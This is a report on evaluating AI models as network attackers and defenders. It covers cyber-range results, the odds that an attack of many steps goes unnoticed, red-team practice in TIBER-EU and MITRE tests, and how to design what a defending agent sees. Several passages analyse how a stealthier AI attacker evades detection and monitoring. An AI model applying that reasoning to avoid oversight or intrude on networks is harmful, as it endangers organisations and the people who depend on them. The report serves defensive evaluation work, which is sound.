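The published accounts do not give the number of alerts raised or actions blocked, even though Zorz discusses the report's caveats at length. That number would help a reader more than another successful run. A run counts as solved whether the endpoint software raises a serious alert in the first hour or no alert until the last hour. In a typical 15.4-hour run, a SOC that needed six hours to respond would have more than eight hours to spare in the first case and would be too late in the second.

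A misconfigured router in the range also gave the attacker a better starting position than AISI intended. It let the model send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, and so reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The results are therefore better evidence about the inner defences than about the outer ones. A well-configured router would drop such traffic, and a SOC that saw it would have an unusually clear sign of an intrusion.

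Other conditions also made the attack easier. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes it harder to steal passwords from memory, because it did not work well on the range's nested virtual machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But the network was small and had no real users, cloud services or forgotten old machines, which many real intruders use to get in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, so the weaknesses had not made the range easy for every capable model.

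### Booz Allen's "defended" network

The American consulting firm Booz Allen runs a test that sounds closer to real conditions. Its Cyber Weapon Index, first published in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), measures how far a model can get through an intrusion on a "live, defended" Windows network. The model controls an attacking machine and issues one command at a time. It makes repeated attempts, some with a stolen employee login and some without, and earns more points the further it gets, up to control of the whole domain. The firm averages this attack score with a separate score for finding software flaws.

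Booz Allen checks each stage against network traffic, security logs, intrusion-detection sensors and the transcript of the attacker's commands, rather than relying on the model's own account. This is a good way to exclude false claims of success, which are a real problem with language models. It also means much of the evidence a SOC would need was probably recorded. But the evaluator had the transcript and knew there was an attack. A SOC would have had to find the same traces among all the other activity, without knowing when or where to look.

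Claude Mythos ranked first of the 18 models in the first ranking, with an attack score of 86 out of 100. It gained full control of the domain in every attempt with a stolen login and was the only model to succeed without one. Three others gained full control, apparently only with the login. In Booz Allen's October 2026 update, *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gained full control in every attempt, both with and without the login.

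Booz Allen doesn't explain what "defended" means. Its report mentions sensors that detect intrusions, but no analyst or program that isolates a machine or blocks an account while the attack is running. It also gives no count of alerts. Unless the firm left a response out of its report, the network was well monitored but had no active defender, so it was more like Zero Energy than like the live contests described earlier.

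The only figure about an active defence is Booz Allen's claim that "counter-AI playbooks" reduced attacker success by more than 95%. These playbooks are plans for misleading an attacking agent, for instance by showing it false information. Booz Allen does not say which models it tested them on or how many runs it made. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that the firm published the index alongside a product for disrupting such attacks, and that nobody has independently checked the figure.

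Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th when it worked alone but rivalled Claude Mythos once Booz Allen connected it to an attack harness. A model's low score on its own can therefore understate what an attacker could do with it, even though testing without a defender inflates high scores.

### The chance of finishing unnoticed

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much a missing SOC could matter. Suppose that an attack has n steps and that defenders notice each step with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker goes unnoticed through the whole attack with probability

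(1 − p)ⁿ

The Last Ones has 32 steps. The last column below applies the result to a model that finishes 6 of 10 undefended runs, as the newer Mythos Preview did, assuming that being noticed once stops the attack.

| Chance of noticing each step | Steps noticed on average | Chance that all 32 go unnoticed | Success rate, down from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 72% | 43% |
| 5% | 1.6 | 19% | 12% |
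| 15% | 4.8 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Even a weak monitoring system can catch a long attack, because the attacker has to go unnoticed at all 32 steps. Defenders who notice only 2.1% of steps have an even chance of catching an attack of this length. Oesch and colleagues considered detection rates of 5% for a new session and 15% for a new process realistic, so the rates in the table's lower rows are not unreasonable. However, an alert that nobody reads doesn't count as noticing a step. If tools flag half of all steps and analysts look into one flag in 50, p is only 1%.

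### When the steps are not independent

Real detections come in clusters, because the same gap in monitoring can hide many steps. Suppose that half of all networks have no monitoring where the attacker moves and that the other half notice 10% of steps. The average is 5%, as in the middle row. But the chance of going unnoticed is now

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9³² ≈ 52%

instead of 19%. Almost all the successful attacks take place on the unmonitored half. Averaging over organisations therefore makes an attacker look less dangerous than it is, since extra monitoring at a well-watched company does nothing for a badly watched one.

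By contrast, differences in visibility between the steps of one attack lower the attacker's chance of going unnoticed. Suppose an attack has 32 steps. Defenders never notice 31 of them but always notice the other, an unavoidable step such as copying the database of all domain passwords. The average chance of detection is about 3% per step. If every step had that chance, the attacker would have a 36% chance of going unnoticed, but here the chance is zero. A SOC can therefore get a lot of protection from a few reliable alerts at points that every intruder has to pass.

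The number of steps is also uncertain. AISI's 32 steps are milestones along a route its designers planned, and an attacker may need many attempts to get past one of them. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents carried out about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. If defenders had a 0.01% chance of noticing each action, independently of the others, the agents would have had a 17% chance of staying unnoticed.

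### From notice to response

An attacker can still finish if defenders respond too late. SimSpace's *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), which combines a survey of 93 security leaders with data from the company's own exercises, finds that detection and response tend to take between one and six hours. SimSpace sells these exercises, so it has an interest in showing that teams need practice, but the range is a reasonable starting point.

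The next table combines these delays with the run times from Zero Energy. It assumes an attack of 32 evenly spaced steps, a 5% chance of noticing each step, and a response that always ends the attack. The percentages are the attacker's chance of finishing before the response arrives.

| Length of the attack | Response after 1 hour | Response after 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 42.6 hours (median, GPT-6 Astra) | 20% | 25% |
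| 15.4 hours (median, GPT-6.2 Astra) | 23% | 38% |
| 5.3 hours (fastest run, GPT-6.2 Astra) | 28% | 100% |

An attacker gains little by working faster against a SOC that responds within an hour, but if the SOC takes six hours, the fastest run is over before anyone can intervene, however good the alerts are. The difference in speed between the two Astra models could therefore matter a great deal on a defended network, even though both solved every completed run. Run times from an undefended test are still useful to a SOC, although the steps in a real attack are not evenly spaced and the worst damage may come well before the end.

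Analysts may also look at a genuine alert and dismiss it, as they did at Organization A. If they wrongly dismiss half the steps they notice, the chance of catching each step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the attacker's chance of getting through 32 steps rises from 19% to 44%.

### An attacker with a reason to be quiet

The calculation so far treats p as a property of the network, but p also depends on the attacker. An agent that expects a defender can scan more slowly, use the network's own administrative tools, or give up a promising route because it would be too easy to detect. On an undefended range, an agent has no reason to do any of this unless the evaluator asks.

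A model that is good at breaking in may not be good at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports separate tests of the two skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of the short tests of network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models were almost level in the tests of evasion, at 52% and 51%. On the Zero Energy range, Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts and Sol in none. An evaluator who used that range to measure overall danger would have missed that skill at evasion had hardly changed.

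Stealth can help an attacker a lot even if it makes the attack less reliable. Suppose a noisy agent always reaches its goal on an undefended range, but a defender would have a 5% chance of noticing it at each step. On a defended network with 32 steps, it would succeed 19% of the time. If working quietly cut the chance of being noticed to 1% per step, the agent would do better overall as long as it still reached its goal in more than 27% of undefended runs.

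Instructions to be stealthy can also trigger a model's safeguards. When Booz Allen told models to avoid detection, OpenAI's general model refused, while its version for cybersecurity work carried out the same task. A test without such instructions may therefore overestimate what an ordinary user could get a model to do against a monitored network.

### Two readings of the same score

A sceptic can fairly say that undefended tests overstate the danger to a well-run organisation. The attacker has unlimited tries, faces no consequences for making noise and often starts inside the network. If it makes a mistake after 14 hours, no defender is there to exploit the mistake. On this reading, Zero Energy shows that the Astra models can find a way through a hardened network when they have as much time as they need, which defenders are there to prevent.

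On the opposite reading, an undefended test measures the attacker's underlying ability, and many real networks are not much better watched. Mandiant's median time to discovery is 14 days, about 22 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Organization A had several security operations centers (SOCs) and still did not act on its alerts. For a small firm with no security staff, Zero Energy's lack of a SOC is realistic, but its dedicated administrator workstation is unusual.

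An attacker can also target many organisations. Even if each one notices 15% of steps, an attacker who always succeeds when undisturbed has about a 42% chance of getting through at least one of 100 similar networks unnoticed. At the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, 100 full runs would cost $16,800. The actual cost might be lower because early detection cuts runs short, but defenders who share what they learn would make later attempts harder.

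Both readings can be right because they answer different questions. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber ability partly by whether a model can carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" by itself. That definition refers to how well the target resists attack and doesn't mention a team watching it, so a hardened range without a SOC is a fair test of the threshold. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that threshold. Predicting how likely a particular bank is to lose its customer data requires estimates of p and the bank's response time, which Zero Energy doesn't provide.

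"Hardened" can also mean different levels of security. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, whereas AISI found that it solved a hardened network every time. The most likely explanation is that the targets differed. AISI's network, Zero Energy, had a faulty router, missing updates and no Credential Guard, so Irregular's "fully hardened" targets may well have been more secure.

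Undefended ranges also quickly become too easy. AISI wrote in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the best models, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders for similar reasons. Stronger controls did not keep the ranges difficult for long. According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer, but the first two models to solve it did so every time.

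### What a weak or an all-seeing defender would change

A defending agent makes the test harder only if it defends reasonably well. On the technology company's range in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the small model alias2-mini removed malware that Opus 4.6 had left in place, but the attacker still took 11 machines, the same number as with no defender. An evaluator who had used only alias2-mini could have reported that AI attackers defeat active defence, even though the defender had not reduced the number of machines taken.

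A defender that can read the simulator's ground truth can instead make attackers look less capable than they are. It always detects the attacker's first step, so if it can also isolate machines immediately, every attacker scores zero. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra would then look equally harmless, even though only one of them can solve Zero Energy.

Between these extremes, a defender can reverse the ranking of two attackers. The table compares the noisy agent from above with a quieter one that reaches its goal in only 60% of undefended runs but has a 1% chance of being noticed at each step. The attack has 32 steps, and in the middle row it ends if the agent is noticed at any of them.

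| Defender | Noisy agent succeeds | Quiet agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None, or one that never responds in time | 100% | 60% |
| Works from imperfect alerts | 19% | 43% |
| Sees the ground truth and responds at once | 0% | 0% |

Only the middle row shows that the quiet agent is more dangerous to a monitored network. That row's two numbers also depend most on the evaluator's choices, because a slightly better detector or a slower response would change both.

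Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a defending language model keeps a range from becoming too easy, since attackers and defenders benefit from the same progress in AI. That may be true, but a defender that keeps improving makes scores harder to compare over time. If next year's attacker succeeds against next year's defender as often as today's attacker does against today's defender, the score won't change, although an organisation that still has today's defences may be in much greater danger. An evaluator can avoid this problem by also running each new attacker against an old defender, or against none.

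## How do red-team exercises on real organisations decide who knows what?

When a red team attacks a real organisation with its permission, the defenders rely on the logs and alerts from the organisation's own tools, gaps included, so nobody has to design what they can observe. The organisers decide who knows that the attack is a test, how much the attackers know at the start, and what happens when somebody catches them.

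### Unannounced tests

In an unannounced test, the defenders do their normal work and treat whatever they find as real, so the test measures their ordinary level of attention. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs such tests at large financial firms, states that security staff who knew of a test would probably be "more observant and alert" than usual.

Over a long attack, a little extra alertness has a large effect. Suppose that defenders normally notice 5% of an intruder's steps, independently of each other, and 10% when they expect a test. An attack of 32 steps then goes unnoticed 19% of the time normally, but only 3% of the time when defenders expect a test. An organisation that had announced its test would wrongly conclude that it normally notices almost every intruder.

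Secrecy also makes the test more dangerous, because defenders who believe an attack is real may shut down systems that customers need. Only the defenders' side is fully realistic, because the testers have to obey the law and finish on time, while criminals may spend months preparing.

### Assumed-breach tests

An assumed-breach test starts inside the network. The organisation gives the testers something an intruder would have to obtain, such as an employee's login or a laptop with remote access, so they can spend all their time on the later stages of the attack. If they had to break in first and failed, the organisation would learn nothing about how its SOC deals with an intruder already inside.

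The defenders lose the trail that a real break-in leaves. If the invented intrusion started this way, the testers would already have the clerk's laptop. The logs would contain no infected mail or attachment, so the SOC would have no chance to catch the attack early. An analyst who later traced the password theft back to the laptop would find no record of how it was compromised. Detection and investigation can both be harder than in a real attack, unless the organisers add the missing records.

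### Purple teaming

In purple teaming, the attackers (red) and defenders (blue) work together openly. The attackers carry out a step, and the defenders check which logs and alerts it produced. If it produced none, the defenders can change a setting and the step can be repeated. This finds gaps in monitoring efficiently, but it cannot show whether anyone would have noticed the attack unprompted, because the defenders know when to look and often where. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) states that purple teaming is not meant to replace the secret part of a test.

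### Who knows about a TIBER-EU test

TIBER-EU is the European Central Bank's framework for testing financial firms with realistic attacks on their live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires significant institutions to run such tests at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). A European Commission regulation sets the technical standards for the tests and closely follows TIBER-EU. It applies to the largest banks and to payment firms that handle more than €150 billion a year, among others, though authorities can exempt a firm.

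A control team inside the firm manages the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping this team as small as possible. The firm's management body, the testers, the supervising authority and an outside threat-intelligence company also know about the test. The blue team is not told, and those who know use a code name for the test where possible.

The threat-intelligence company typically spends about four weeks studying the firm and the groups likely to attack it. The head of the control team then chooses at least three attack scenarios from the company's proposals. The testers have at least 12 weeks for the attack, so they can work slowly and wait between steps. Twelve weeks is six times the median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

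The control team is much like an evaluator who holds the ground truth. The testers report to it at least weekly, and it must be told about every detection. Its members must keep all this from colleagues they work with every day. If the firm improperly tells its blue team about the test, the authority may withhold the attestation, the document confirming that the test followed the rules.

### When the defenders catch the testers

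A TIBER-EU test continues after the blue team detects the attack. The blue team will probably treat it as real and escalate it, and the control team should normally let this happen, because the test is also meant to measure the response. The ECB wants the control team to step in only if the response would harm the business or involve outsiders unnecessarily, for instance if the blue team is about to shut down critical servers or has gone to the police.

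The control team then looks for a way to continue the test in secret. It can explain what the blue team found with a cover story, such as a local penetration test, or tell the testers to pause until the defenders are less alert. The ECB warns that testers often return from a pause by the route the defenders have already discovered.

A cover story protects the secret, but analysts who hear that one set of alerts came from an authorised test may dismiss the next set too quickly.

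If the blue team has learned of the test and it cannot continue in any other way, the authority can approve limited purple teaming. In "catch-and-release", the blue team reports each suspicious finding to the testers, who confirm whether it is theirs. The blue team then releases the machine or account it has blocked, and the attack continues. The blue team knows that there is a test but doesn't know the targets. In a "war game", it knows the targets as well. Detections at this stage are weaker evidence of how the SOC would handle a real intruder.

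CISA handled this problem differently in its two 2026 exercises. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), only one of the two SOCs detected and contained the first intrusion. At that organisation, insiders gave the red team another machine.

### When the attackers get help

TIBER-EU calls that kind of assistance a "leg-up". If the testers cannot advance, the control team may give them information or access to a system, with the authority's approval. The testers plan possible leg-ups in advance, with deadlines, and the final report must list every one they received.

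The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) limits this help. The control team should not hand over the targets themselves or switch off security controls. The firm may brief the testers before they start, but only on things that an advanced attacker with more time and no legal or ethical limits could have found out.

Leg-ups let a firm test its response to the later stages of an attack more often. Suppose testers have a 50% chance of breaking in and then a 50% chance of reaching a critical system, where the third stage is to copy its data. Without help, they reach the third stage in only one test out of four, so a firm that runs a test every three years would see how it handles data theft about once in 12 years. With leg-ups, every test covers all three stages.

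But the testers' overall success rate no longer shows how likely a real attacker is to succeed. In the example, an unaided attacker succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time, while testers with leg-ups for the first two stages succeed 50% of the time. The multiplication is also valid only if the stages do not affect each other. A SOC that nearly caught the break-in might watch more closely afterwards, and a leg-up removes that warning.

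### The replay

After the attack phase, the control team tells the blue team about the test. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The blue team then writes its own, which must state what it detected at each step of the attack and give the corresponding log entries. The testers and the blue team go through the whole test together within ten weeks of the end of the attack.

A purple-teaming exercise follows, in which they can repeat parts of the attack on the live systems. The ECB suggests several kinds of step to repeat, and each points to a different weakness:

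| What happened to the attacker's step | Likely weakness |
|---|---|
| It left no visible trace in the blue team's logs | Missing data |
| The logs recorded it, but nobody detected it | Detection rules or threat hunting |
| It raised an alert, but the blue team handled the alert wrongly | Judgement, or missing context |
| The blue team responded, but the response did not work | Means of response |
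| The response closed the route, but the attackers still reached their goal | Speed, or a second route |

A plain detection rate would count the first three rows as the same failure. *APTInvestBench* similarly distinguishes, for language models, between actions that can be proved from the logs and actions that the model found. The distinction is less exact for human analysts because they may have to explain why they dismissed an alert weeks earlier.

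### MITRE's announced adversaries

MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations take almost the opposite approach, testing commercial detection products whose vendors volunteer to take part. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Trifiletti describes how MITRE's staff study a real hacking group, rebuild its methods as an attack on an artificial network, and work out what a product should be able to detect.

MITRE tells vendors in advance which attackers to expect. One invitation, MITRE Engenuity's *ATT&CK Evaluations*, named the groups Wizard Spider and Sandworm. For the 2024 round, MITRE (2024) announced that the test would cover common ransomware behaviour and North Korean attacks on Apple computers. A vendor can study published reports on such attackers and improve its detection rules before the test begins.

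Vendors may also change their products' settings during the test. Cynet, a participant, advertised that in 2024 it was the only vendor to detect and block everything with no false positives or configuration changes. In a real intrusion, a SOC that misses a step cannot adjust a sensor and have the step repeated.

MITRE divides the attack into small steps and grades the product on whether it showed a detection for each one, and in how much detail. According to Sophos, another participant, the highest grade requires the product to identify the ATT&CK technique. No analyst has to notice the alert among thousands of others or act on it. The test also had fairly little background noise for years, and MITRE Engenuity listed such noise as a new feature in 2024.

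These rules make sense for comparing products. A buyer may want to know what a product can show when its settings are right, without the skill of a particular SOC affecting the result. But the result is close to the best the product can do, so an ordinary customer should expect less.

### Managed services, where MITRE withheld the adversary

MITRE has also evaluated managed service providers, whose analysts monitor other organisations' networks. It did not tell the analysts beforehand who the adversary was, so they could not prepare rules for a particular group and had to work out what kind of intruder they were facing, as a security operations centre would. One of the adversaries was menuPass, a group with suspected links to China's Ministry of State Security.

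The analysts still knew that MITRE was going to attack. Withholding the adversary's name keeps them from preparing for that adversary specifically, but not from being more alert than usual, so these rounds fall between the product tests and a TIBER-EU test in how much the defenders know. For a third round, MITRE Engenuity announced cloud-based attacks and added containment and post-incident analysis, which brings the test closer to a SOC's whole job than detection alone.

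### The 2025 round and the vendors who left

The latest published results for products date from December 2025. MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. According to SC Media, the round included MITRE's first attack on cloud systems and its first test of whether products detect an attacker's reconnaissance. MITRE also gave more weight to reliable alerts that a security operations centre can act on.

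SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that several of the 11 participants advertised detection rates of 100%. MITRE's attacks use only some of ATT&CK's techniques, so a perfect score on an announced attack is weak evidence of how well a participant would detect other attacks.

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of participants in the evaluations fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to prioritise its own product work. Techzine cites another explanation, that taking part had become mainly a publicity exercise.

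MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, admitted to Poireault's magazine that the team makes the test harder each year and sometimes gets the balance wrong. Trifiletti describes changes in participation as natural. These explanations can both be true. Vendors need staff to prepare for an announced attack, and if several vendors score 100%, they gain little from that work beyond advertising.

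Some vendors have joined PIVOT, a new British programme run by the testing company SE Labs, including Palo Alto Networks, which had left MITRE's test, and CrowdStrike and Sophos, which had stayed in it. PIVOT's testers follow each attack to the end and distinguish a product that stopped the attack early from one that detected something but let the attacker continue. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027. MITRE's evaluations are also continuing, and Field Effect (2026), a managed-service company, announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 round.

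### What Defence Cyber Marvel gives its defenders

Large training exercises also have to give the defenders their tools. In Defence Cyber Marvel, a five-day British military exercise in February 2026, about 40 blue teams defended simulated military networks against human red teams. More than 2,500 people from 29 countries took part. The company Elastic supplied the monitoring, and its employee Garside describes it in detail in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*.

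Each team had a private workspace in a shared SIEM, with Windows and Linux operating-system logs, EDR data, recorded network traffic and Elastic's full set of detection rules. A language model could explain alerts, help write searches and group related alerts into a likely attack. On the second day, the teams gained access to data from a second network.

At its peak, the system took in 800,000 events per second, or about 20,000 per team. At that rate, a team would receive as many events in four to seven seconds as one campaign in the Cyber Defense Benchmark contains (75,000 to 135,000 records). Nobody could read this much data, so the exercise's organisers evidently expected teams to rely on alerts and automated tools.

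But Elastic also weakened its own product by setting the EDR software to report attacks without blocking them and switching off the detection of malicious code in memory. Garside explains that this feature finds most of the red teams' hidden programs, so leaving it on would have spoiled the exercise. Late in the week, once the attackers had a firm foothold, the defending teams could use the full product. Red teams then complained about losing connections to the machines they controlled. Elastic has an interest in presenting its product as effective, but the complaints support its account.

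The defenders therefore had both too much information and too little. Few real SOCs have such complete data from the first day, and every team knew that an attack was coming. Yet a customer with the same EDR product could have used the memory detection that these teams lacked. TIBER-EU rules out switching off security controls to help the attacker. Switching off memory detection is easier to defend in a training exercise, because 40 teams would learn very little without an intrusion to investigate.

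The red teams also had unusual help from a language model, which they could ask about known weaknesses in the networks they were attacking. Referees scored the blue teams on detecting attacks, reporting incidents, restoring systems and keeping them available, so a team could not win by disconnecting everything.

### Which rules carry over to a defending agent?

Much of TIBER-EU's secrecy is necessary because people remember and talk. A defending agent that starts every run from the same state cannot recall an earlier attack, so the evaluator does not need a code name or a cover story. But the agent's instructions serve as its briefing. If they mention an intruder, the test is no longer unannounced, and the agent has the misleading base rate described earlier. The closest equivalent to an unaware blue team is an agent given instructions for routine monitoring, worded the same whether or not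 an attack takes place.

An agent that has forgotten every previous run may still score well if its developers watch each attack and then improve its instructions or detection rules. They are then preparing for a known adversary, like the vendors in MITRE's product tests. To test how the agent handles unfamiliar attacks, the evaluator has to keep the attack secret from the developers, as MITRE did with the managed services.

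An agent can be tested many times, which makes it much easier to study than a human team. A SOC that catches the testers in its only test in three years might catch nearly all intruders or only half of them. If an agent detects the attacker in 60 of 100 independent runs, its true detection rate for that kind of attack is probably between 50% and 70%. Repeating a single scripted attack gives a precise detection rate for that attack only.

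An evaluator who can repeat runs also has less need for leg-ups and catch-and-release. The evaluator can save the network at several stages of an attack and start separate runs from each, even if the agent would have stopped the attacker at the first stage. Each saved state should include the logs of everything that came before. Otherwise, as in an assumed-breach test, the agent has no trail of the earlier stages to find. TIBER-EU's limits on help for the attacker apply here unchanged, as does the duty to report that help.

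By contrast, the control team's duty to stop a harmful response mostly doesn't apply in a simulation. On an isolated range, the evaluator can let the agent shut down a critical server and measure the damage, which no bank would allow. The rule about outsiders still matters if the agent can send email, because the agent might report the simulated attack to a real company or the police.

The 12-week attack phase is much harder to copy. Evaluators who shorten it lose the long periods when a good defender has to leave harmless activity alone.

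The joint replay carries over well, except that an agent without memory cannot explain afterwards why it ignored an alert. If asked, it can only guess from the transcript. But the transcript records which searches the agent made and what they returned, so the evaluator can sort each missed step into the rows of the table above. The evaluator can then add a missing log and run the same attack again. A human SOC cannot repeat the test this way, because after the replay its staff know how the attack went.

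## How should an evaluator choose, test and report what the defender sees?

An evaluator should decide what the test has to prove before choosing what the defending agent sees, because a view that suits a test of one claim can invalidate a test of another. Anthropic warns in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". According to Ghanem, AISI works in this order, designing its ranges around the needs of its risk modelling.

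### Matching the view to the claim

| Claim | What the defending agent should see | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| This model is skilled at threat hunting | Raw logs with weeks of ordinary activity, an inventory and change records, but no alerts | Attack steps found; harmless events flagged |
| This product is safe to run on our network | The organisation's own telemetry and alerts, with their gaps and delays | Machines lost; legitimate work interrupted |
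| This model would be dangerous in an attacker's hands | Varies: several defenders, from none to a well-equipped SOC | The attacker's success against each |

A hunting test withholds alerts, but not the knowledge of the network that human hunters have.

A product test must reproduce the monitoring faults of the network where the product will run. Suppose a bank wants to let an agent isolate machines overnight, but three of its old servers have no EDR and its cloud records arrive 20 minutes late. If the evaluator repairs these faults for the test, the result won't show how the agent would perform on the bank's actual network.

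An evaluator testing an attacking model can report separate results for no defender, a SOC that responds within hours and a SOC that responds within minutes. Readers can then look up the result for the defence most like their own.

### The virtualisation gap and the modelling gap

The most detailed guidance on building such tests comes from a workshop that the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute, ran with partners in November 2025. In their April 2026 paper, Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the artificial network and a real one, including its machines, users and intruders. The modelling gap arises when a designer turns the artificial network into a task by choosing the agent's observations, actions, timing and rewards.

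The test has a virtualisation gap if the simulated administrators in the invented intrusion never create accounts. It has a modelling gap if they do create accounts but the agent receives only one bit per machine and never sees an account name. The Swedish range narrowed the virtualisation gap by running real operating systems with simulated users. Reducing the alerts to 11 types of attack step still left a modelling gap, which more realistic machines would not have closed.

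Hicks and colleagues advise designers to narrow the modelling gap by building observations from real monitoring tools, logs and alerts, with realistic noise and delay. As described earlier, they warn against "magic" observations and against omitting what any operator would know. They also object to showing the defender only a few bits per machine, because this hides the designer's assumptions about what the defender knows.

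A test can still be realistic if its designer leaves out a data source that a real SOC has, as long as the agent doesn't need that source to test the evaluator's claim. Hicks and colleagues point out that irrelevant data make learning harder and give an attacker more inputs to manipulate.

Timing also affects what the defender knows when it acts. In many simulators the attacker and the defender take turns, but on a real network both act at once, and restoring a server may take far longer than scanning one. Suppose an attacker moves to a new machine every five minutes and an alert takes 20 minutes to arrive. The attacker will have moved four times by the time the defender reads the alert. A turn-based simulator that delivers the alert before the attacker's next move hides this problem. Hicks and colleagues recommend modelling delays and the duration of actions explicitly or, if the simulator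 has to keep turns, checking how much they affect the trained agent.

The guidance is for reinforcement learning and reflects experience more than experiments. With a language model, the modelling gap lies in the instructions, the search tools and the point at which the software cuts off long results. Closing the gap can also be a significant engineering challenge, as a British defence research programme found when it trained an agent in a simulator called PrimAITE and moved it, with some success, to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware.

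### Running the same attack under several views

An evaluator can measure how much the defender's view matters by changing only what the defender sees and keeping the attacks and the defender the same. A run where the defender sees the full ground truth gives an upper bound, and a run with no defender gives a lower bound. The numbers below are invented.

| View | Machines lost | Needless isolations | Share of possible gain |
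|---|---|---|---|
| No defender | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Alerts | 9 | 6 | 30% |
| Alerts and searchable logs | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Alerts, logs and an inventory | 5 | 1 | 70% |
| Ground truth | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The last column is

(L₀ − L) / (L₀ − L*)

where L is the number of machines lost under the view in question, L₀ the number lost with no defender and L* the number lost with ground truth. With alerts, this is (12 − 9) / (12 − 2) = 30%.

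The same agent loses between two and nine machines depending on the view, so an evaluator who published only one of these results could make it look excellent or poor. The full table also helps with deciding what to improve. Better monitoring could save at most three of the five machines lost under the most complete realistic view. The agent loses the other two even when it knows exactly where the attacker is, so saving them would take a faster or better response. Giving the agent the inventory saves only one machine but prevents three needless isolations, which a count of lost machines would not show.

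The two bounds are not strict. On the Swedish range, doing nothing sometimes beat every automated defender, so an agent can fall below the lower bound. Agents can also do worse with more information, as some models in *APTInvestBench* did when they had more logs. If the attacker's behaviour doesn't depend on the defender's view, an ideal agent could never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever it didn't need. An agent that does worse with ground truth than with alerts is therefore using information badly.

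A language model can read either view, so the evaluator can easily keep the defender the same. A reinforcement-learning agent usually expects input of a fixed size and has to train again for each view, so the evaluator should keep the training method and the number of training steps the same. Oesch and colleagues did this when they varied the detection probabilities in CybORG.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from July 2026, provides a small real-world comparison of two detection systems. AISI staff used AI models to attack a staging copy of their research platform, a separate copy for trying out changes. It had the same detection systems as the platform in daily use. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, with a sensor on each host and regular scans of the cloud environment, flagged some of it,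 such as repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

A defending agent connected only to the basic system would have had no alert to respond to, however capable it was. AISI does not report what share of the attack the better system flagged, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The copy also had no real data or production users, and unexpected traffic probably stands out more on a quiet network.

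### Tracing each step

Comparing views shows that information matters, but it doesn't show where the defender lost track of the attack. To find where this happened, the evaluator can check each step in the attacker's log against the defender's records.

| Stage | Steps | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker carried out the step | 20 | – |
| It left a record the agent could read | 14 | 70% |
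| It raised an alert | 9 | 64% |
| The agent acted on the alert | 4 | 44% |

The defender caught 4 of the 20 steps (20%). Six steps were missing from the logs, so it caught 4 of the 14 it could have seen (29%). The second figure is a fairer measure of the agent's skill, and *APTInvestBench* also leaves out steps missing from the logs.

The stages can also help the evaluator decide what to repair first. If every step left a record and the other rates stayed the same, the agent would catch 20 × 9/14 × 4/9 ≈ 6 steps. If the rules raised an alert for all 14 recorded steps, it would also catch about 6. If it acted on all nine alerts it receives, it would catch 9. In this case, it makes sense to work on the agent's handling of alerts before the logs. An agent that isolates a machine at every alert would also catch nine steps, so the evaluator has to check that needless isolations don't rise.

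An evaluator should report both percentages, because removing logs can raise the one that is fairer to the agent. If the agent could have read only the nine records that raised alerts, it would have caught 4 of 9 visible steps (44%), but the network would have been no safer.

One attack is also a small sample. Even if the steps were independent, 4 out of 14 would be consistent with a true rate between about 8% and 58% (95% confidence). Steps in one attack usually depend on each other, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

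Tracing is harder when the defender can stop the attack. If the agent notices the third step and cuts the intruder off, the other 17 steps never happen. The agent has then noticed only one step out of three, which looks mediocre even though the defence was nearly perfect. The evaluator can report how far the attacker got in the live run, and trace the steps in a separate run where the range records the agent's responses without carrying them out. An agent that hunts may also find steps that raised no alert, and these need a separate row.

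### What to report

To judge a score, a reader needs at least seven facts about the test. The entries below describe an invented test on a network of 37 machines.

| Item | Example of a sufficient entry |
|---|---|
| Sources | Windows logs and EDR alerts from 34 machines; nothing from the other three; no cloud logs |
| Retention | 30 days of logs; the attack begins on day 12 |
| Delay | Alerts arrive after one minute, other records after five |
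| Query rights | 50 log searches; no commands on live machines |
| Hints | Instructions for routine monitoring, the same in runs without an attack |
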